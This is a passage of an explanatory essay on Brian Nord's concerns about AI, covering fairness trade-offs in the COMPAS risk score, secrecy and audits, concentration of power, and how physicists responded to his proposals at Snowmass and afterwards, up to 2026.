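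Choosing which condition to give up is a moral decision that better training data cannot settle. In the example, a court could insist on wrongly flagging 20 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group while still catching 70 per cent of reoffenders. A flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a version of this on the Broward data, with error rates equal across races and probabilities that remain accurate for each race. But if a judge sees only the word "high", it would still imply a different likelihood of reoffending depending on the defendant's group.

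ProPublica's error rates are therefore weak evidence that skewed data made COMPAS unfair, because the same pattern could arise from perfect data when the groups' base rates differ. A better reason to distrust the data is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that US police clear only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the base rates are skewed, which also skews every fairness calculation above.

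Nord's complaint about secrecy holds up best. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but not the calculations, so defendants couldn't check their own scores. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula and found that the score seemed to depend on age along a curve, although the company's documentation implied a straight line. After allowing for this, they no longer found that the score had to depend on race, and they argued that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a straight line too. (ProPublica's published model actually sorts people into three age bands, which still only roughly approximates a curve.) Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction either. They put the number of inputs at 137, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had already objected that most of those items play no part in the risk score.

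Secrecy is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple published formulas, using little more than age and past crimes, predicted reoffending just as well. Nord's complaint about oversight is also sound. ProPublica found that New York began using COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to nearly the whole state by 2010, but published no full evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation ignored race. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of Hispanic defendants in the same Florida data, reports that experts want outside auditors to test such scores. Audits and open formulas would have helped here whichever definition of fairness one prefers.

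### Who gains from an accurate system

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem has an exception for perfect prediction, which helps show why Nord's worry about power is separate from the worry about bias. If a court knew exactly who would reoffend, its score would satisfy all three conditions of fairness, but the government could still use it to imprison people for crimes they hadn't yet committed.

Nord told Astrobites that, for any technology as disruptive as AI, people should ask "How will this be used to concentrate power?" and how it could distribute power more evenly. He thought it could still be used to distribute power, but that time was running out. In the Gizmodo interview, he credited Pratyusha Kalluri, the AI researcher who later led the study of surveillance patents, with advancing the same idea.

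In the Nature essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, Kalluri (2020) argued that researchers overwhelmingly try to give decision makers accurate information and do remarkably little for the people affected by the decisions. Those people need ways to investigate, contest and influence a system "or to even dismantle it". She objected that almost any system can be made to fit words like "fair". The question of who gains power is harder to evade, since one can check who chose what to predict, who sees the result and who can appeal.

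Some writers worry about a different kind of power, control over AI itself. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing data, computing infrastructure and money, and that this gives them their position in AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on a public "right to AI", criticizes the growing share of design decisions made by a small set of companies and others. Kalluri connects the two kinds of power, because systems that are very expensive to train favour those who can pay. Nord's examples are mostly about power over the people a system watches or judges, which a user such as a sheriff can have without owning the computing infrastructure.

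One objection is that accurate tools also protect people. According to Symmetry, Buolamwini's thesis included finding missing persons and monitoring health among the uses of facial analysis. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. Getting rid of the scores could leave defendants with a judge's hunches, which may be just as biased and are harder to audit. ProPublica reported that Virginia judges who used a risk score in 2014 sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders they assessed to alternatives to prison. The state's prison population also grew much more slowly after 2005 than in the decade before, though the score was surely not the only cause.

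Wisconsin used a score very differently. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the score's inventor testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge cut the term to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. Virginia and Wisconsin used different tools, but the outcomes differed more because of how judges used the scores than because of how accurate the scores were.

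Nord can accept all of this, since he asks how AI might even out power as well as concentrate it. His claim is weaker if it means that accurate systems generally favour the powerful. He told Gizmodo that this is what "we're seeing across the globe", but he cited no comparisons of life with and without the technology. Nearly any useful invention helps people who can afford it, so without such comparisons the claim doesn't distinguish AI from other inventions.

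The remedies for concentrated power also differ from those for bias. Giving a defendant the right to challenge a score takes rules about what institutions may predict and what they must disclose, not more photographs or better error estimates. In some places, these rules include bans, such as those on face recognition that Nord noted cities were attempting. ProPublica's investigation is an example of power shifting the other way. The journalists used ordinary statistics, but they could do so only because Florida's public-records law required the sheriff to hand over the scores.

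## What Nord asks of physicists and how they have responded

Nord made most of his practical proposals in the January 2021 Gizmodo interview. They range from a question physicists can ask themselves to new government agencies. The proposals that are easier to carry out would generally do less to change what police forces and companies do with AI.

### Whether to build an algorithm

Nord said he used to ask mainly how fast he could discover things, but now he also has to ask whether he wants to do AI work and whether it is right to build a particular algorithm. He called this "a fundamental rethinking of the order of operations". He gave no test for answering these questions and no example of an algorithm he had decided against building.

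Suppose a postdoc has an idea for better domain adaptation, which would help her study galaxies but might also help a face-recognition company. She can't tell how likely that is, or whether the benefit to hospitals would outweigh the harm to the people the company targets. If she drops the idea, someone else may well publish it. She will probably pursue it despite Nord's question, and she may be right to.

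The question is more useful if a physicist has options besides building and not building. In *AI Ethics & Responsible Data Science for Physicists*, a lecture at a SLAC summer school, Thais suggested asking of any machine-learning project in physics whether it is reproducible and "What technology transfer could happen?" For side projects, she also suggested asking where the data come from and who will benefit or be harmed. A physicist could publish her answers with the paper. Thais's 2020 essay describes a precedent from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which would require a statement on ethics and social consequences with every submission that year. Such a statement doesn't bind anyone who uses the method, but it may warn them where the method fails.

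Similarly, the National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) says that computer scientists cannot prevent every problem with products that others build on their research, but that they still have obligations and can make misuse less likely.

### Ladders and algorithms

At the institutions Nord knows, people have to go through a written safety checklist before they take out a ladder. He asked why AI has nothing similar.

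The ladder check works because the hazards are familiar and the person at risk is usually in the building. Some uses of AI in science are similar. Nord and colleagues mentioned in their 2019 white paper that machine learning had replaced people in sorting proposals for the committees that allocate telescope time. A network that sorted them badly could damage an astronomer's career, but an observatory could test it beforehand on old proposals. A university could likewise test a network for selecting PhD students on old applications, though it would also have to ask whether the old decisions were fair.

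Spillover is much harder to put on a checklist because the harm may come years later, through people the laboratory has never dealt with. Nord wants safety to cover this too, and told Gizmodo that his safety concerns "don't end when I walk out of work". The most a laboratory could do is ask where a new method might be used and record the answer.

Physicists would not need a new bureaucracy to consider how new algorithms might be used outside physics. Large physics projects already go through design and readiness reviews that cover safety. Hansen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Climate of the Field*, a Snowmass paper on working conditions in physics, proposed that these reviews also cover how a collaboration treats its members. The reviews could include a question about the outside uses of new algorithms as well. However, a few people with a modest computing budget can develop an algorithm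 without any such review.

Nord also wants institutions to let people with expertise speak freely. He described no case of a laboratory silencing someone and proposed no specific protection, so it is unclear what would satisfy him. But physicists do have reasons to keep quiet. *Community Engagement Frontier* records their concern that criticising the US funding agencies could hurt their grant applications, and notes that none of the existing channels for feedback was anonymous. The complaint was about funding in general, but a junior physicist with doubts about a funder's AI programme would be in the same position.

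### Training and outside experts

Nord said that "maybe" algorithm developers should have to meet more educational requirements before they release their work. Engineering enforces a similar requirement through accreditation. According to the American Physical Society article *To Manage Future Risks of Emerging Technologies, Train Physicists in Ethical Decision-Making*, every undergraduate engineering programme in the United States teaches ethical decision-making because the accrediting body, ABET, requires it. An engineering degree without that accreditation is worth little professionally. Physics departments face no comparable pressure, so ethics teaching would have to spread from one department to the next. Courses for physics students would also miss people who, like Nord, took up deep learning after their degrees.

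Nord doesn't think physicists can develop policy alone, because they lack a background in social science or the study of technology. He wants them to develop it with social scientists and ethicists. The National Academies likewise do not expect computer scientists to become experts in those subjects.

Hansen and colleagues were more specific about how such a partnership might work, although their subject was workplace culture. They wanted funding agencies to pay the outside experts, and suggested that a collaboration might give one of them a non-voting seat on its council. Payment matters because a sociologist has little professional reason to spend months advising a telescope project. Nord described people from several disciplines building a policy together, and a non-voting seat falls short of that.

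### The plan that astronomers were to write

In the sixth recommendation of their white paper, Nord and his co-authors asked astronomers as a profession for community-wide conversations and working groups on the social uses of algorithms, and for a "strategic plan" for astronomy's role in dealing with the consequences.

They did not say who should convene the groups, what the plan should contain or who would pay for it. That left the survey committee, which was free to ignore a white paper, with very little to fund. Their third recommendation, on work with industry and other fields, is much more practical and lists sabbaticals, fellowships and workshops.

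The timetable is also odd. Each recommendation is labelled with how soon it should happen. The fifth, which would require astronomers to publish their algorithms openly, is labelled "short", while the sixth is labelled "long". Astronomers who followed both would release their algorithms well before they had a plan for the social effects. The "long" label may only reflect that a conversation across a whole profession takes years. Even so, the paper could have recommended a quick first step, such as a search for surveillance patents that cite astronomers' work.

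By the time of the Gizmodo interview, Nord had taken part in a workshop on these issues at the University of Chicago and some early discussions at Fermilab. He said the field still lacked the "critical mass" to develop policy. He proposed building a coalition by showing colleagues that the harms extend beyond race and ethnicity and could affect them too.

### Agencies and safety thresholds

Nord's most ambitious proposal is to create agencies for algorithmic accountability, which could be local, national or inside institutions. He also wants policies that set how safe an algorithm must be before anyone uses it on people or other living things.

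Nord wants an agency to ask questions at the beginning, which for a general method means while a physicist or computer scientist is still developing it. He admits that nobody knows the eventual uses at that point. A safety threshold would instead apply just before use, when the agency can see what the system does and to whom. Most of the burden would then fall on the company or police force, which has a specific use to defend. The threshold is therefore more practical, though it would leave astronomers with little to do.

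Setting the threshold is difficult. A face-analysis program that often fails on darker-skinned women could still meet a limit on overall error if the test set contained few of them. The agency could instead set a limit for each group, but with risk scores like COMPAS it would then have to choose between definitions of fairness that generally can't all be satisfied at once.

Accurate surveillance is one of Nord's main worries, but a perfectly accurate face-recognition system would pass any test of error. To address such surveillance, an agency would need the power to ban particular uses of a technology, as cities do when they ban police from using face recognition. Nord supports wider action of that kind, but he did not say whether his agencies should have that power.

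Physicists who wanted such an agency would also have to persuade politicians. They are already quite good at lobbying for their own funding. *Community Engagement Frontier* reports that in 2019 almost 70 particle physicists visited the offices of all 541 members of Congress to ask for research money. During Snowmass, some physicists wanted to use the same organisation for other causes, while others feared that agreeing on positions would be hard and that the field might suffer. They reached no consensus, and the report pointed people with wider causes to larger bodies such as the American Physical Society.

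### Two letters to Snowmass

Nord sent Snowmass a letter on the ethics of computational research in 2020. He and colleagues also sent one on workplace culture that year, which had far more effect.

The reference code on the ethics letter shows that it went to the groups on public policy, diversity and machine learning, among others. None of these had the social effects of physics as its main subject. The organisers created a group for that in March 2021, after the deadline for letters. In December 2021, three months before contributed papers were due, *Snowmass@LBNL Community Engagement Overview* (Kravitz, 2021), a set of slides for physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, listed "AI and HEP (ethical algorithms)" among the new group's topics. HEP stands for high-energy physics.

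*Report of the Topical Group on Environmental and Societal Impacts* (Bloom, Boisvert and Headley, 2022) summarises the five papers the group received. Three were about the environment, one was about laboratories and their neighbours, and one was about preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The white paper that Nord had told Gizmodo he and others would write was not among them. None of the report's 16 recommendations concerns AI.

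This looks more like a shortage of authors than a rejection. Kravitz told his audience that many topics still needed help, and Bloom and colleagues based their report on the papers they had. The group had also held workshops on carbon emissions and local communities, but not on AI.

Bloom and colleagues did discuss one outside use of physicists' technology, monitoring nuclear reactors. Reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, so a large enough detector could show from a distance whether a reactor is running. Physicists are developing similar detectors for basic research, and the report encouraged them to keep working with non-proliferation experts. This is a much easier subject than surveillance because the outside use was welcome and a government agency was already paying for research on it.

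The letter on culture had more influence. It recommended rethinking workplace norms through strategic planning, giving everyone in the field a say in decisions, and working with experts in subjects such as anti-racism and social science. LBNL's *Climate of the Field From the Top Down* (2021) lists it among a dozen letters that would contribute to a paper on the climate of the field. Hansen and her ten co-authors, who did not include Nord, then organised their own recommendations under the three recommendations in his letter. *Community Engagement Frontier* repeats all three almost word for word among its goals for the whole field.

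That is a success on paper, but the same report admits that particle physicists had "essentially set aside" many of the recommendations on public engagement from the previous Snowmass, in 2013. Nord's co-written papers on power in physics are also part of this work on culture. They are about how physicists treat one another, so they are relevant to who gets to object to an algorithm, but only indirectly to what happens to it.

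### Ethics in the machine-learning report

Snowmass's publications on AI included some discussion of ethics. Shanahan, Terao and Whiteson (2022) raised it in two places in *CompF3*, the machine-learning group's report. They wanted physicists to train students in "the ethics and efficacy" of technologies such as machine learning, and the field to assess the ethics of agreements with companies, since a non-disclosure agreement may conflict with open science.

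The sentence on students is in a paragraph that cites the white paper on cosmology by Dvorkin, Nord and others, though for its emphasis on diversity, so Nord may have had some influence on it. The passage on companies covers how the agreements would affect science, but not how the companies would use the methods.

In their report, Shanahan and colleagues noted that computer scientists were trying to understand the impact of AI research. They advised particle physicists to "participate thoughtfully", arguing that this helps AI develop. They did not discuss surveillance or military uses, and mentioned face recognition only as another area, like self-driving cars, where people want to understand how a model reaches its answers and how far to trust it. This comparison supports Nord's view that the methods overlap, but Shanahan and colleagues saw the overlap as good news because physicists can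 learn from others' work.

Other planning documents present spillover as an achievement. *The Future of High Energy Physics* (2022), the Snowmass report on computing, credits particle physicists with contributions to deep learning "well beyond our field". *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), the strategic plan that followed Snowmass, promotes particle physics as a way to train people the United States needs in AI and other areas. Its section on ethical research gives two key principles, telling the truth and treating others with respect. Neither requires physicists to consider who else will use their code.

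### Colleagues who agree

Thais is the physicist whose views are closest to Nord's, but she did not get them from him. She told Symmetry that a 2017 talk by the AI researcher Kate Crawford alerted her to bias in face recognition. In *Physicists' Involvement in AI and AI Ethics*, an abstract for a 2020 meeting, she was already arguing that physicists must consider the broader effects of AI. Her essay that July does not mention Nord.

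In the essay, Thais asks more of individuals than Nord does. Thais wants physicists to find out how AI is used where they live, question researchers whose work is ethically doubtful, and offer their technical skills to campaigns against unwarranted surveillance. A physicist could start on any of these without waiting for a laboratory or a government to act. Helping the campaigns might also do more good than worrying about the ethics of a galaxy classifier, because it addresses a system already in use on people.

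Thais responded to Nord directly, though briefly, in her SLAC lecture, where she included his Gizmodo interview, one of his talks and his Snowmass letter in a list of resources for physicists. Kazuhiro Terao, an editor of the Snowmass machine-learning report, had asked her to cover ethics at the laboratory's 2023 summer school on AI in fundamental physics. He told Symmetry that learning about bias encourages a healthy scepticism about what AI can do. This is a good reason to teach the subject, but it mainly concerns protecting physics from bad results. Thais also taught ethics that summer at Argonne National Laboratory, as her slides for *AI Ethics and Responsible Data* show.

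Thais sees an opportunity for physicists as well as a duty. They know many of the biases in their experiments and can measure them, so she thinks physics is a good "sandbox" for learning to build models that avoid bias. In her lecture she had students examine decisions about people as if they were reviewing a physics paper. With software that predicts crime, for example, they had to consider that people don't report every crime and that the software affects what it is meant to measure. If police patrol an area more because of a prediction, they will probably record more crime there, and the prediction will seem right.

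She acknowledged that such questions are usually answerable in physics but may not be elsewhere. This limits the sandbox's usefulness, because a method that works when physicists know the right answer may fail when the only labels are police records. If the method does work, it will also improve face recognition for anyone who uses that technology.

Similar points also came up in a panel on emerging technologies at the American Physical Society's leadership meeting in January 2023, although the society's article about the panel doesn't mention Nord. An audience member pointed out that most US physicists get almost no ethics training. Robert Rosner, then the society's president, said he would support adding it. Another panellist, Julia Phillips, said that physicists were "ill-equipped" to decide what it means to be human without help from other disciplines, which is close to Nord's case for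 partnership.

The panel also cited Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon as physicists who influenced policy. They joined the debate over how to regulate nuclear technology, and their push for civilian input led to what is now the Federation of American Scientists. Nord's coalition would have a harder time. Politicians listened to those physicists partly because physicists had built the bomb, but on AI politicians are more likely to turn to computer scientists and AI companies.

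### Developments up to 2026

Sarah Demers, a Yale physicist who was a group leader for community engagement at Snowmass, is now co-writing a policy statement on AI in physics for the American Physical Society. The Snowmass report suggested this route for causes other than funding. A statement could give physicists an agreed position to take to Congress, which they lacked in 2022. It would help Nord's cause most if it covered what others do with physicists' methods as well as how physicists use AI in their own research.

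German physicists have so far concentrated on their own research. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a paper from researchers who study the universe and matter, holds scientists fully responsible for their work and for what they publish. One of the main concerns in the paper is that scientists will lose skills if they delegate too much to AI, which has become more pressing as AI has improved. Nord is concerned instead with how physicists' AI affects other people.

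The US government made AI for science a national programme in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The mission directs the Department of Energy, which funds Fermilab, to combine its laboratories' computing power and scientific data in a platform for training AI models. If those models prove useful well beyond science, the spillover argument will apply more clearly to the national laboratories than it did to a few astronomers looking for lenses. Asking individuals whether they should build a particular algorithm will also be less useful, because the department and the laboratories will make most of the important decisions.
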